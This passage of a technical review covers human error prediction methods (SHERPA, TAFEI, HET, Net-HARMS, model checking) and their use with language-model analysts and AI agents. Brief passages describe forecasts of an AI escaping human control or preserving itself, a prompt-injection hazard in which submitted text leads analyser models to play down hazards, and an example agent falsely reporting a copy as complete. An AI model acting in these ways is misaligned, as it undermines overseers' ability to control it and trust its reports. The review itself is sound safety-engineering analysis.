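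In 2009, Stanton and his colleagues tried combining techniques as well as analysts, as Kirwan had recommended. The combined predictions were better than those of SHERPA, human error HAZOP or HEIST alone, but not better than those of HET alone. The researchers still recommend using several techniques and several analysts. Their results suggest, however, that an aircraft manufacturer that could afford only one technique could use HET without getting worse predictions, at least for a landing.

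### Which differences between the techniques hold up

The best-supported difference is that TAFEI produces fewer false alarms than SHERPA. It did so both when experts analysed the ticket machine and when beginners analysed the chocolate machine. This would be expected, since TAFEI is restricted to listed states.

It is less clear whether SHERPA or TAFEI finds more real errors. SHERPA did better with the students, but TAFEI found ten types of error at the ticket machine and SHERPA found nine. A difference of one type of error between two experts means very little. The students' results are better evidence, but they come from one simple machine.

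The claim that either technique beats unaided judgement also depends on the chocolate machine experiment, and the finished HTA may explain some of the advantage. The researchers supplied the HTA in both the vending machine and the landing experiments, so they tested how well people use an error list or a matrix once someone has described the task correctly. An analyst who has to write the HTA could leave out a step, and would then miss every error in it.

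HET outperformed SHERPA, human error HAZOP and HEIST in tests that used a single kind of task, and the people who ran those tests had also designed HET. Stanton took part in most of the other tests too. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent group would be more likely to choose a task that doesn't suit the technique.

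## Use in hospitals and industry, and the criticism of step-by-step analysis, 2003 to 2026

While researchers tested the techniques on vending machines and cockpits, other people began to use them on their own work. Most seem to have chosen SHERPA. Read and colleagues counted 151 citations of Embrey's 1986 paper by the end of 2020 and 50 of Baber and Stanton's 1994 paper on TAFEI, though citations are only a rough guide to use. Five studies from 2018 to 2024 give a fair idea of how doctors, nurses, pharmacists and safety engineers use SHERPA.

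### Five tasks, from tube feeding to fuel tankers

Three of the studies come from hospitals. *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting* (Omondi, Serem and colleagues, 2018) examines how Kenyan nurses feed sick babies through a tube in the nose, a job they often share with the mothers. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* (Lavelle, White and colleagues, 2020) analyses an operation in which three doctors together put a breathing tube through a patient's neck. *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression* (Lucey, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) covers a common operation that frees a trapped nerve in the wrist.

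In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* (Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2022), seven English pharmacists met in three group discussions to go through the task of dispensing a prescription. In *Human error identification and risk assessment in loading and unloading*, Mirzaei Aliabadi, Mohammadfam and Khorshidikia (2024) followed road tankers in Hamadan, Iran, as they were loaded with fuel at a terminal and unloaded at a fuel station.

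| Task | Bottom-level steps | Errors predicted | Commonest errors | Errors with no recovery step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tube feeding | 47 | No total given | Omitted action (at 44 steps) | No total given |
| Tracheostomy | 395 | No total given | No count given; 65% of steps are actions | No total given |
| Dispensing | No total given | 88 | Omitted check (19), omitted action (15) | About 26 in the final check alone |
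| Carpal tunnel surgery | 46 | 46 | Steps left out or unfinished | No total given |
| Tanker loading | 49 | 37 | Omitted action (12), unfinished action (10) | 25 (68%) |
| Tanker unloading | 10 | 14 | Omitted action (6) | 14 (100%) |

Omissions are common among the predicted errors in every task for which counts are available, but this may reflect the method more than the workers' behavior, since omissions are the easiest errors to list. The researchers in Kenya listed an omission for 44 of the 47 steps. They also asked a panel of eight nurses how often people missed each step. All eight said that people rarely or never missed 16 of the steps, so at least 13 of the 44 predicted omissions are ones that these nurses considered rare.

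That is the closest any of the five studies came to testing its analysts' predictions. None reports comparing them with recorded incidents. Omondi and colleagues support their choice of SHERPA by citing validity scores of 0.74 to 0.8 and reliability of 0.65 to 0.9. The vending machine and cockpit experiments, which did not involve patients, produced several lower figures.

Lavelle and colleagues could have roughly checked their error ratings against the four tracheostomies they filmed. They expected an error more than once in 50 operations at 52 of the steps, at least once in 100 at another 133, and at least once in 1,000 at another 102. If these ratings are right, an average operation contains at least about 2.5 errors (52/50 + 133/100 + 102/1,000). The four films should then show about ten, but the article includes no count of the errors in them.

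A longer list of errors isn't necessarily better. Two earlier studies of pharmacies, in Germany and Serbia, used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team brainstorms how each stage of a process could fail. They found 30 and 39 failures, compared with 88 errors identified using SHERPA. Ashour and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the extra errors matter as much.

### Gaps in the tanker worksheet

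The tanker study shows how much of the HTA can be left out of the list of errors. Before loading, a driver may have to wash out the tank with kerosene. The HTA divides this into 12 steps, which include switching off the engine and connecting a cable to earth the truck, so that static electricity can't cause a spark. But the worksheet treats washing as a single task with two errors, washing omitted and washing unfinished, and lists impurities and overfilling as the consequences. The analysts predicted an explosion if the driver forgets the earth cable while loading, but they didn't analyse the same step for washing.

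The HTA itself also has a problem. One of the errors with the highest risk scores in unloading is disconnecting the hose before closing the valve, which could spray fuel. In the HTA for washing, however, the worker disconnects the pipe first and closes the valve afterwards. The HTA for unloading has no step for closing the valve. The tank should be empty by then, which may be why nobody noticed, but a worker who followed the steps exactly would make the error.

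### When recovery depends on one check

In the pharmacy, most errors have the same recovery step, the pharmacist's final check. About a third of the 88 errors occur during that check, and nearly all of these have no recovery step. The exception is failing to confirm that all the prescriptions belong to one patient, which the pharmacist could still notice when checking the label on the bag. The same person makes both checks, and no step follows the label check.

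The tanker worksheet has a similar weakness. Of the 12 loading errors with a recovery step, seven depend on someone comparing the truck's papers with the loading platform. Four of these seven leave old fuel in the tank, and it is hard to see how the papers could reveal that. The next step, inspecting the drain valves, would be a better recovery step for these four because it is meant to confirm that the tank is empty. But the analysts gave skipping this inspection the highest risk score of any loading error and listed no recovery step for that error.

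For the tracheostomy, the doctors most often relied on checklists to recover from errors, but they also thought that people were quite likely to skip the checklists or leave them unfinished.

A recovery step can reduce the harm from an error only when it works. If someone picks the wrong medicine for one item in 1,000, and the final check misses one in 20 of these errors, the wrong medicine would reach a patient in one item in 20,000. English pharmacies dispensed 1.01 billion items in 2019, so this would happen about 50,000 times a year.

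SHERPA's worksheet makes such combinations hard to see. The pharmacists gave "wrong medicine dispensed" as the consequence of not checking a medicine's name, but this happens only if someone has already picked the wrong one. That earlier error is in a different row, and the probability column describes how often people omit the check, not how often a patient gets the wrong medicine.

### From "critical or not" to risk scores

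SHERPA originally marked an error as critical or not, and rated its probability by whether anyone knew of a case. The Kenyan study kept probability ratings close to the original ones, from "never known to happen" to "known to happen frequently", but like the other four studies it graded the harm. The two studies of operations also put numbers on the probabilities and multiplied two ratings to get a risk score.

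| | Tracheostomy (2020) | Carpal tunnel surgery (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability 1 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Probability 3 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 |
| Probability 4 | Above 1 in 50 | Above 1 in 50 |
| Criticality 1 | Unnoticeable effect | Unnoticeable effect |
| Criticality 2 | Temporary effect, not life-threatening | Temporary effect |
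| Criticality 3 | Potentially life-threatening | Permanent effect |
| Low risk | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Medium risk | 3 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| High risk | 6 to 7 | 7 to 12 |

The scales look almost the same, but they can put the same error in different classes. The surgeons rated failing to sterilise the skin before the injection as fairly likely (3), with a temporary effect (2). The score of 6 is a medium risk on their scale but a high risk on the tracheostomy study's scale. Lucey and colleagues found no high risks in the operation, but they would have found four with the tracheostomy study's cut-off.

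The older scale also has gaps. It has no category for a permanent injury that is not life-threatening, such as a numb finger. The class "6 to 7" should presumably be "6 or more", because no two ratings multiply to 7, and the possible products 8, 9 and 12 fall outside the three classes.

Multiplying the ratings also hides differences that a surgeon would care about. Leaving air in the syringe, which is unlikely but could do permanent harm (1 × 3), scores the same as skipping the checklist at the end of the operation, which is likely but has no noticeable effect (3 × 1). Misidentifying a crease in the wrist scores 4, so it ranks above leaving air in the syringe. With the original yes-or-no column, an analyst who counted permanent harm as critical would have marked only the air in the syringe. Multiplying also makes a probability rating of 3 count three times as much as a rating of 1, although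 an error in the higher band is at least ten times as likely.

Lucey and colleagues relied on published studies, the agreement of five surgeons and observation of 20 operations, rather than measuring the probabilities. An error that happens on average once in 50 operations has about a 67% chance of not happening in a sample of 20, so an analyst who watches 20 operations learns very little about which of the four bands an error belongs in.

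Verbal ratings have a different weakness, because the meaning of "occasionally" depends on how often people do the task. If a pharmacy dispenses 2,000 items a week, an error that affects one item in 2,000 will happen about once a week. The staff might well call that frequent, but it would be in the lowest band on the surgeons' scale. The pharmacists also found harm difficult to rate. A label that tells someone to take two paracetamol tablets instead of one, four times a day, would normally do little harm, but they would rate the harm much higher for a patient with a liver problem. Ashour and colleagues conclude that such ratings describe an average case.

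### Fuzzy scores

Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues tried to deal with this vagueness using fuzzy logic. Five experts rated each error's probability and severity in words, from "very low" to "very high". Each word covers a range of numbers. "Medium" fits 3 perfectly and fits less well towards 2 or 4, so 3.5 counts partly as "medium" and partly as "high". Rules such as "if both ratings are high, the risk is high" combine the ratings, and a program turns the result into a single number on a scale up to 25.

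Each expert got points for job, experience, education and age, and their opinion was weighted by their share of all the points. The chief engineer's weight was 0.285 and one operator's was 0.142, so the engineer's opinion counted about twice as much as that of someone who does the work.

The ranking is surprising. In unloading, the highest score (15.18) went to driving off without disconnecting the earth cable, which breaks the connection. Leaving the engine running scored lowest of all 14 errors, although the worksheet lists sparks and an explosion as the consequence. One of the two lowest-scoring loading errors, pulling the loading arm out too early, could spray fuel over the operator and start a fire. Perhaps the experts thought drivers almost never make these errors. A manager who sees only the final number can't tell whether a low-scoring error is harmless or just rare, and two decimal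 places make the opinions of five people look more precise than they are.

### The criticism from systems thinking

Some critics think single steps are the wrong thing to study, however good the scales are. Read and colleagues bring together arguments that safety researchers such as Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel, Nancy Leveson and Sidney Dekker have made since the 1980s. They distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones such as a jumbo jet, which engineers can take apart, study in pieces and put back together. An airline is complex because its people react to each other and to events, so nobody can understand it by studying one part at a time.

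An accident can happen when everyone does their job in the normal way but their actions interact dangerously. An analyst looking for an error at each step would find none. Read and colleagues conclude that predicting what individuals will do can't show how safe the whole system is.

The critics also say that error analysts misunderstand how workers adapt. Workers constantly adjust what they do because no procedure fits every situation, and the same adjustments that usually make the work succeed occasionally cause accidents. A pharmacist who puts one prescription aside to deal with an urgent one has departed from the HTA, but may well have done the right thing. Ashour and colleagues acknowledge that their HTA shows dispensing as a line of steps, while real pharmacists juggle several tasks and change the order. Rasmussen added that work changes gradually under pressure to save money and effort,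 and can move towards the limits of safety without anyone deciding that it should. An HTA describes the work at one time, so the analyst would have to keep repeating it to notice these changes.

Error lists also direct attention to the people who do the work, although managers, designers and regulators make decisions that matter just as much. Read and colleagues suggest that one reason is that front-line workers have written procedures, so anyone can see when they depart from them. A manager who can't afford more staff, by contrast, seems to be making a reasonable compromise.

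The Kenyan study is a good example. In one of its hospitals, two nurses on a typical shift looked after a unit with 40 cots, all of them full. If half the babies needed tube feeding every three hours, each nurse would have more than three feeds an hour, each with up to 47 steps. The main remedies in the worksheet were training and a checklist. These might help a nurse who doesn't know the steps, but a checklist would add work for a nurse who has no time. Omondi and colleagues understood the staffing problem, which was the reason for their study, but the worksheet has no row for the decision to have two nurses.

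The other studies produced many remedies of the same kind. Ten of the 46 in the carpal tunnel worksheet begin with the words "Remember to". In the tanker study, the remedy for forgetting the handbrake is a sign. The pharmacists proposed 35 remedies, and Ashour and colleagues sorted them with a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs that ranks remedies higher the less they depend on how people behave. Five were strong, such as separate work areas for urgent and routine prescriptions. Fourteen were intermediate, including barcode scanning, and 16 were weak, half of them training or education. Nobody suggested a dispensing robot, and Ashour and colleagues think the pharmacists may have kept to changes within their power or budget.

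The tracheostomy study is an exception. Its doctors classified each remedy by whether it would change the individual, the equipment, the surroundings or the organisation, and 340 of the 996 entries concerned the organisation. Analysts can evidently start with a single step and identify a change that only a manager could make, but the error list doesn't prompt them to.

### Why the critics still want error prediction

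Read and colleagues still recommend that analysts use these techniques to predict errors during design, while keeping the wider system in mind, and they consider them suitable for comparing designs. Their view carries some weight because two of the four have worked on such techniques, Steven Shorrock on TRACEr and Paul Salmon on HET.

Much of the criticism is about accident investigations, where blaming human error tends to shift attention from finding causes to punishing someone, and hindsight makes the mistake look obvious. These problems don't apply in the same way to an error that hasn't happened yet, and Ashour and colleagues see the lack of anyone to blame as an advantage of SHERPA. A designer who learns that pilots may confuse two switches can change the switches, as Chapanis did on the B-17, without needing to understand the whole organisation the pilots work in.

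The objection about interactions is harder to answer. TAFEI covers some interactions, but only between one person and one device. SHERPA has codes for communication errors, and the tracheostomy HTA includes 24 communication steps, most of them during the operation. An analyst can therefore predict that one doctor will fail to tell another something, but the second doctor's resulting error would go in a separate row or be left out.

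### Net-HARMS: following failures through a network

Net-HARMS (the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System) was designed to keep the error list and add the connections. It began with outdoor activities such as school camps. According to the Outdoor Council of Australia's *Clare Dallat final thesis presentation*, Dallat found that risk assessments for these activities focused on the staff who lead them and rarely considered the rest of the system.

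The analyst starts by describing the tasks of the whole organisation, including those of managers, and draws them as a network in which a line joins any two tasks that affect each other. The analyst then applies a list of failures, adapted from SHERPA's, to each task and uses the lines to work out how each failure would affect the connected tasks. Dallat, Salmon and Goode call the results emergent risks, meaning risks that arise when risks in different parts of the system interact.

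For a school canoe trip, the office might collect forms about the children's health and swimming ability, and an instructor might decide who sits with whom. If the office sends the forms late, a step-by-step analysis would record a delay in the paperwork. Following the link from the paperwork to the instructor's task shows that two children who can't swim may end up in the same canoe, even though the instructor has done nothing an observer would call an error.

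This takes far more work. Suppose a network has 20 tasks and 40 one-way connections, and the list has ten types of failure. Applying the list to every task gives 200 possible failures. For each connection, any of ten failures in the first task could lead to any of ten in the second, which makes 40 × 10 × 10 = 4,000 combinations. If two connections lead out of every task, there are 80 routes that are two connections long, which give 80,000 combinations of three failures. In practice the analyst has to use judgement to ignore most of these combinations, as when deciding which errors are credible in SHERPA.

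Unlike the five SHERPA studies, the first study of Net-HARMS compared predictions with real accidents. Dallat and colleagues report that the method identified almost all the risks in a set of accident data from the same field. The result is encouraging but, like the 98% in the 1987 calibration study, it doesn't measure false alarms.

*Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, a later study by Dallat, Salmon and Goode, also examined false alarms. The researchers found high validity when they pooled the analyses of several participants. Experts who reviewed the false alarms thought they might be credible risks. The experts could be right about the rarer ones, but if their opinion is enough to count a prediction as correct when no accident supports it, the method's predictions become very difficult to disprove.

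### Risks of AI systems that did not exist yet

Some of the same researchers have used related methods on imagined AI systems. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023), McLean, King and colleagues, including Baber and Stanton, considered an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do the same broad range of mental tasks as a person) in charge of a road transport system. Instead of Net-HARMS, they used EAST Broken Links. In this method, the analyst draws networks of the tasks, the people and machines, and the information that passes between them. The analyst then breaks one link at a time, for example by supposing that a message doesn't arrive, and works out what could follow.

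The analysts identified 363 risks to the system's goals of safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. They also described risks beyond those goals, including that the AI might escape human control or act to preserve itself. Breaking a link can lead an analyst to ask what happens if an instruction to the AI has no effect. It doesn't suggest that the AI might ignore the instruction to keep itself running, so the analysts presumably had to think of that themselves.

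Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, imagined a similar AI flying uncrewed combat aircraft. They used Broken Links together with Broken Nodes, a method in which the analyst draws a diagram of the system's purposes, functions and equipment, then supposes that one of these fails. The risks fell into five categories: poor performance, goals that don't match what people want, superintelligence, over-control, and enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities they have handed over to the machine.

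Nobody can sort these predictions into hits and false alarms while the systems exist only as designs. The figure of 363 also depends on how many links the analysts drew. If they had divided the road system more finely, they would probably have found more risks without the system being any more dangerous.

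## Having machines generate and judge the possible errors, 2010 to 2026

Combinations of errors soon become too numerous for an analyst to examine, so researchers have tried two ways of automating the work. In one, a program alters a correct task by fixed rules and tests whether any altered version ends in an accident. In the other, a language model reads about the task and analyzes it much as a person would.

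### Altering a task by rule

The agent's plan for archiving last year's records ends with three steps: copy the folder, check the copy against the originals, and delete the originals. Under the HTA plan, the agent deletes the originals only if the check succeeds. Copying sometimes damages a file without warning. The unsafe state is one in which some records have no undamaged version left.

A program could alter this sequence using four rules:

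| Rule | Altered versions | Versions that can lose records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omit a step | 3 | Omitting the check |
| Repeat a step immediately | 3 | None |
| Swap two neighbouring steps | 2 | Deleting before checking |
| Apply a step to the wrong folder | 3 | Checking the wrong folder; deleting the wrong folder |

Four of the 11 versions are unsafe. Omitting the copy is harmless, because the check then finds no copy and the agent stops.

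Applying the rules twice gives 121 versions, though some are identical. A 20-step plan has 79 versions with one error, 6,241 with two and nearly half a million with three.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. It doesn't have to run each version separately, because many versions lead to the same state. For example, checking the copy twice leaves the folders as they were after the first check. If the model checker reaches an unsafe state, it prints the sequence that led there, called a counterexample. If it finds no unsafe state, it has proved the system safe as modelled, for the kinds and number of errors the analyst allowed.

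The proof depends on how the system is described. If the analyst had assumed that copying always works, only one of the 11 versions would be unsafe, the one that deletes the wrong folder, and omitting the check would appear harmless.

### An overdose caused by correcting an error

Matthew Bolton's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling*, showed that a program could generate the errors and test their effects. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) then applied the idea to a radiation therapy machine loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s.

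The machine has two modes. Electron mode treats shallow tissue, while X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current and a device called a spreader to weaken the beam. Firing at X-ray power without the spreader could kill the patient. The model checker found no such case among the 1,648 states that the machine and a faultless operator could reach.

The researchers then let the program replace any action with no action, a repetition or a different action, up to a maximum of one error. The model checker found a fatal sequence in 44 seconds:

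1. The operator wants electron mode but presses "X" instead of "E". The machine sets X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
2. The operator sees the wrong treatment on the screen and goes back.
3. The operator presses "E". The spreader moves away, but the power takes longer to change.
4. The operator confirms the treatment, waits for the ready signal and fires. The beam is still at X-ray power.

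A SHERPA analyst would probably have entered step 2 as the recovery step for pressing the wrong key. The operator notices the error at that step and corrects it as the procedure requires, but the correction removes the spreader too soon. To find this by hand, an analyst would have to follow the machine's state through the recovery, which isn't part of filling in SHERPA's worksheet.

The researchers changed the design so that the machine signals "ready" only at the correct power. The model checker then searched 114,708 states without finding an overdose, and the new design remained safe with up to four errors.

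The number of states grew exponentially with the number of errors allowed. In a separate test of a task with only two correct actions, allowing eight errors and 16 possible actions used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Bolton's taxonomy

The 2012 rules alter single actions, but people also skip or restart whole parts of a task. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass generated these larger errors by having the operator misapply the conditions for starting, repeating or finishing an activity. Bolton (2017) combined the two approaches in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*.

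The taxonomy starts from a task model, which resembles an HTA but has exact conditions instead of plans. Every activity and action is always in one of three states: ready, executing or done. In most errors, an activity or action changes state when the conditions don't allow it, or fails to change state when it should. The others involve a wrong value or object. Most of the examples below come from Bolton's account of using a coffee machine.

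| Mode | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion | Starts something at the wrong time | Refills the water while collecting the finished coffee |
| Omission | Treats something as done when it isn't | Takes the coffee and leaves the used pod in the machine |
| Restart | Begins an activity again before finishing it | Starts the whole brewing task again halfway through |
| Delay | Fails to start or finish on time | Pauses after lifting the handle |
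| Substitution | Uses the wrong value or object | Puts in a tea pod |
| Misremembrance | Stores the wrong information in memory | Remembers that a guest wanted tea |

Bolton divides these modes further by the condition the person violated, giving 41 types of error for activities and 11 for single actions. Leaving the pod behind is a "post-completion omission", because the person has reached the main goal but not finished the activities under it. The photocopier user who leaves without their card makes the same error.

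The taxonomy covers repetition, wrong order and extra actions, which have no separate codes in SHERPA. For instance, a step done too early counts as an intrusion because the task model doesn't allow it to start then.

Bolton also argues that the violated condition shows why the error happened, since it identifies the information the person failed to attend to. The coffee drinker attended to the full mug but not to the pod. This is only part of the cause, however, because it doesn't distinguish an interrupted person from a tired one. The taxonomy also assumes that the person knows how to do the task, so it covers slips but not wrong diagnoses such as the reactor operator's blocked pipe.

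### Thirty-nine routes to friendly fire

Bolton, Molinaro and Houser (2019), in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, built the taxonomy into a program and applied the program to an Apache helicopter. In their model, the pilots fly between targets on both sides of a border, ask for clearance by radio and fire only on hostile targets. They allowed errors in one activity or action at a time. This took 56 runs, which visited about 3.3 billion states in 34 hours.

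In the model, pilots who made no errors never fired on their own side, but 39 different errors could lead a pilot to do so. Many of these errors are alike. In 23 of them, the pilot does something else instead of asking for clearance. Two others amount to firing when the pilot shouldn't, which people could predict without a model checker.

In six of the errors, the pilot remembers the wrong location, gets clearance to fire on it, then fires at the friendly target ahead. Real friendly fire incidents with Apaches have followed this pattern. The researchers regard the match as evidence that the method is valid, but they had set out to reproduce documented failures, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made without knowing about them. They had no helicopter on which to test the other errors.

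The newer method handles large numbers of errors better than the 2012 version, which had to add new activities to the task for every extra error. The newer program only relaxes the conditions for changing state, so in the researchers' tests the number of states grew roughly in proportion to the maximum number of errors.

The method treats every error as equally possible, so an engineer can't use it to decide which of the 39 to deal with first. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) added error probabilities to this line of work.

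### A language model as the analyst

Building a formal model takes a lot of expert work, whereas a language model can start from a written procedure. An early system of this kind, described in *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), estimates the probability of a human error using IDHEAS, a family of methods from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but it doesn't list the possible errors at each step.

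KRAIL first gives a description of the case to four agents, all of which use a language model:

- The first identifies the task, its goals, its typical errors and its complexity.
- The second describes the conditions in which people do the task.
- The third works out what mental activity it requires.
- The fourth looks for time limits.

The system then chooses five descriptors, including the kind of mental failure and the performance shaping factor. An expert can correct these before the program uses them to find an error rate in the published IDHEAS tables.

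The researchers tested KRAIL with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 96 cases, and counted a descriptor as correct if it appeared among the system's first five suggestions. The largest group, 59 cases, concerned how familiar the situation was to the worker. With five examples in the prompt, the system was right about the task in 95% of these cases, the kind of mental failure in 89% and the performance shaping factor in 78%. It was right about "other factors" in 67%, so it got all five descriptors right in at most 67% of these cases.

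The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers took the correct answers from the same tables they gave the system. The system had to match each case to an entry in them. An analyst using SHERPA has to think of errors that may not be in any table.

KRAIL took about 100 seconds per case, much less than a doctoral student took to do the same classification by hand. Whether the four agents helped is less clear. In the same cases, when adding the agents changed the choice of performance shaping factor, it made the choice worse 57% of the time. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao and Tong, 2026) has since used several language models to simulate teams of operators.

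No one seems to have published a test of a language model doing SHERPA, writing an HTA or carrying out a human error HAZOP. Human Reliability proposes extending SHERPA to work that people share with automated systems, but the proposal isn't about who does the analysis. The closest tests use other methods.

Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two nuclear plant accidents, each starting with a ruptured steam generator tube, and to analyse them with a version of IDHEAS. Two experts in the method reviewed the result. The model's output showed extensive knowledge of nuclear plants and identified six important operator tasks that could fail. The experts thought the model had divided the work too finely, though they didn't call the tasks wrong. For example, it separated cooling the reactor from lowering its pressure, which operators do together.

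The model also skipped the task analysis that the method requires and mixed in terms from other methods. Skipping the task analysis would be a serious fault in SHERPA too. But the prompt didn't include the method's instructions, so the model had to rely on its training. The study doesn't report what percentage of the experts' findings the model recovered, or what percentage of the model's own findings were implausible.

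### New failures and inflated scores

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring false alarms. The team used four language models (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning-14B and OpenAI's oss-120B) to look for failures in radiotherapy planning software. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 (23%) as vague, implausible or irrelevant, and set aside 67 as duplicates. The remaining 79 were new, although an earlier expert analysis of the software had already listed 290 possible failures.

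The new failure that the experts rated highest was staff skipping a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. The second was everyone leaving the responsibility to someone else. Users at two South African hospitals considered these risks plausible but said their own procedures made them unlikely.

The study doesn't show what share of the 290 known failures the models could have found, because the team removed known failures from the list. It also doesn't show how well the models would have done alone, because the team guided them with repeated questions and every member had at least three years' experience with the software.

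The models were worse at rating risks. They gave each failure scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and the team multiplied the three. The average product was 110 for the models and 36 for the experts. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher score when two models suggested the same failure. But a 2025 review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, also describes language models' risk scores as inconsistent and in need of human checking.

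Studies of hazard analysis give some evidence about what language models miss. A 2024 presentation, *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, compared ChatGPT with human analysts using STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands in a system. After coaching, ChatGPT found some of the items it had missed, but it never found others. Qi, Zhao and colleagues concluded in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (2025) that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human help but could outperform experts in a carefully designed process. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, found that a structured process supplied with relevant documents produced better hazard lists than an ordinary language model, but less complete ones than experts working alone.

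These results support using a language model to suggest additions to an expert's list, but they don't show that its own list is complete enough to use alone. Current models are far more capable than most of those tested, so some of these faults may have disappeared. A new test could use the same design and sensitivity index as the vending machine experiments, with a language model in place of the students.

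### Complete searches and broad ones

A model checker finds every failure within the limits the analyst sets, but someone must first describe the task and the machine correctly. Bolton and colleagues warn that the results could be meaningless if that description is wrong. A language model can suggest failures that nobody put in a formal model, such as two people each thinking the other has checked the treatment plan. But if it leaves a row of the worksheet empty, the reader can't tell whether the step is safe or the language model missed a failure.

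The radiation machine example shows the opposite weakness. A language model given only the operator's instructions cannot take into account that the power changes more slowly than the spreader moves. Even given the full design, it might analyze each error separately and record the obvious recovery as sufficient.

A language model could draft the formal model, the model checker could search it for counterexamples, and the language model could then sort those by how credible they are. An engineer would still have to check the formal model against the real system.

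### When planner and reviewer make the same mistake

Suppose 10 of every 100 plans an agent writes contain a serious flaw, and a reviewing model misses 20% of flaws on average. If its misses are unrelated to what caused the flaws, about two flawed plans will get through. But if the reviewer relies on the same false assumption that led to the flaws, it could miss all ten.

In the archive example, the planning and reviewing models might both rely on the assumption that the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days. The planner leaves out the check on the copy because it seems unnecessary. The reviewer flags the omission but enters "restore the deleted files" as the recovery step. If the service deletes files permanently, both are wrong for the same reason, and running the reviewer again may not help.

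Hildebrandt and Arigi's test had this weakness because the same model wrote the accident descriptions and analysed them. They suspected that two of the pressure settings in the model's account came from different plant designs. A model that had combined the two designs by mistake might well fail to detect the error when analysing the accident.

Using a different model may help, but different models can have much in common. In the radiotherapy study, 67 of the 146 relevant suggestions were duplicates, so the models often found the same things. This doesn't directly show that they also missed the same things.

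In the 1987 calibration study, the analysts disagreed mainly because they knew different things about the equipment. This suggests that giving the reviewer information the planner didn't have, such as the storage service's actual settings or records of past failures, may help more than asking a second model the same question.

Several reviewers also need a reliable way to combine their answers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to a tool that uses language models for hazard analysis. One hazard is that the tool compares findings only by their wording, so it counts the same finding twice or drops it, and misreports how far the models agree. Another is that the submitted text contains instructions that lead the models to play down hazards. An agent's plan could also contain such instructions if the agent copied text into it from a web page.

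Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI help in safety engineering, draws on research into this tendency, called automation bias. Nair and colleagues guarded against it by scoring each failure without looking at the models' scores.

The assumptions a model checker uses about a storage service come from its input, which a person or language model writes. If the same language model writes both the plan and the formal model, both may contain the assumption that deleted files are recoverable. In the formal model, however, that assumption has to appear as an explicit rule, which an engineer can compare with the service's settings.

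## Which error modes fit AI agents: comparison with failure studies of 2025 and 2026

Most of SHERPA's error modes apply to tool calls because they describe what an observer would see, such as an action on the wrong object. But SHERPA has no code for some of the errors that agents make most often.

### The 24 modes as tool calls and messages

Suppose the agent that archives last year's records has a longer task. It has to read the company's record-keeping rules, choose a copying tool, copy the folders, update the archive's index, check the copy, ask an administrator for approval, and delete the originals. The table gives an example of how each SHERPA error mode could occur in this task.

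| SHERPA mode | What the agent does | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 Too long or too short | Waits ten seconds for a copy that takes an hour, then goes on | New meaning |
| A2 At the wrong time | Starts copying while staff are still editing the records | Unchanged |
| A3 In the wrong direction | Copies an old archive over the current records | New meaning |
| A4 Too much or too little | Deletes two years of records instead of one | Unchanged |
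| A5 Misaligned | Puts dates in the index column meant for customers' names | New meaning |
| A6 Right operation, wrong object | Updates the wrong customer's record in the index | Unchanged |
| A7 Wrong operation, right object | Moves a folder instead of copying it | Unchanged |
| A8 Left out | Never makes the copy | Unchanged |
| A9 Left unfinished | Copies nine of the twelve monthly folders | Unchanged |
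| A10 Both wrong | Deletes this year's folder instead of copying last year's | Rarely applies |
| C1 Check left out | Doesn't check the copy | Unchanged |
| C2 Check left unfinished | Checks only the first 100 files | Unchanged |
| C3 Right check, wrong object | Compares the originals with an older copy | Unchanged |
| C4 Wrong check, right object | Compares the file names but not the contents | Unchanged |
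| C5 Check at the wrong time | Checks the copy after deleting the originals | Unchanged |
| C6 Both wrong | Compares only the file names, in an older copy | Rarely applies |
| R1 Information not obtained | Doesn't open the rules on keeping records | Unchanged |
| R2 Wrong information obtained | Opens an outdated version of the rules | Unchanged |
| R3 Retrieval incomplete | Reads only the first part of the file | Unchanged |
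| I1 Information not communicated | Doesn't ask for approval | Unchanged |
| I2 Wrong information communicated | Tells the administrator that the copy is complete when it isn't | Unchanged |
| I3 Communication incomplete | Asks to "tidy up the server" without mentioning deletion | Unchanged |
| S1 Selection omitted | Uses the default tool without considering the others | Rarely applies |
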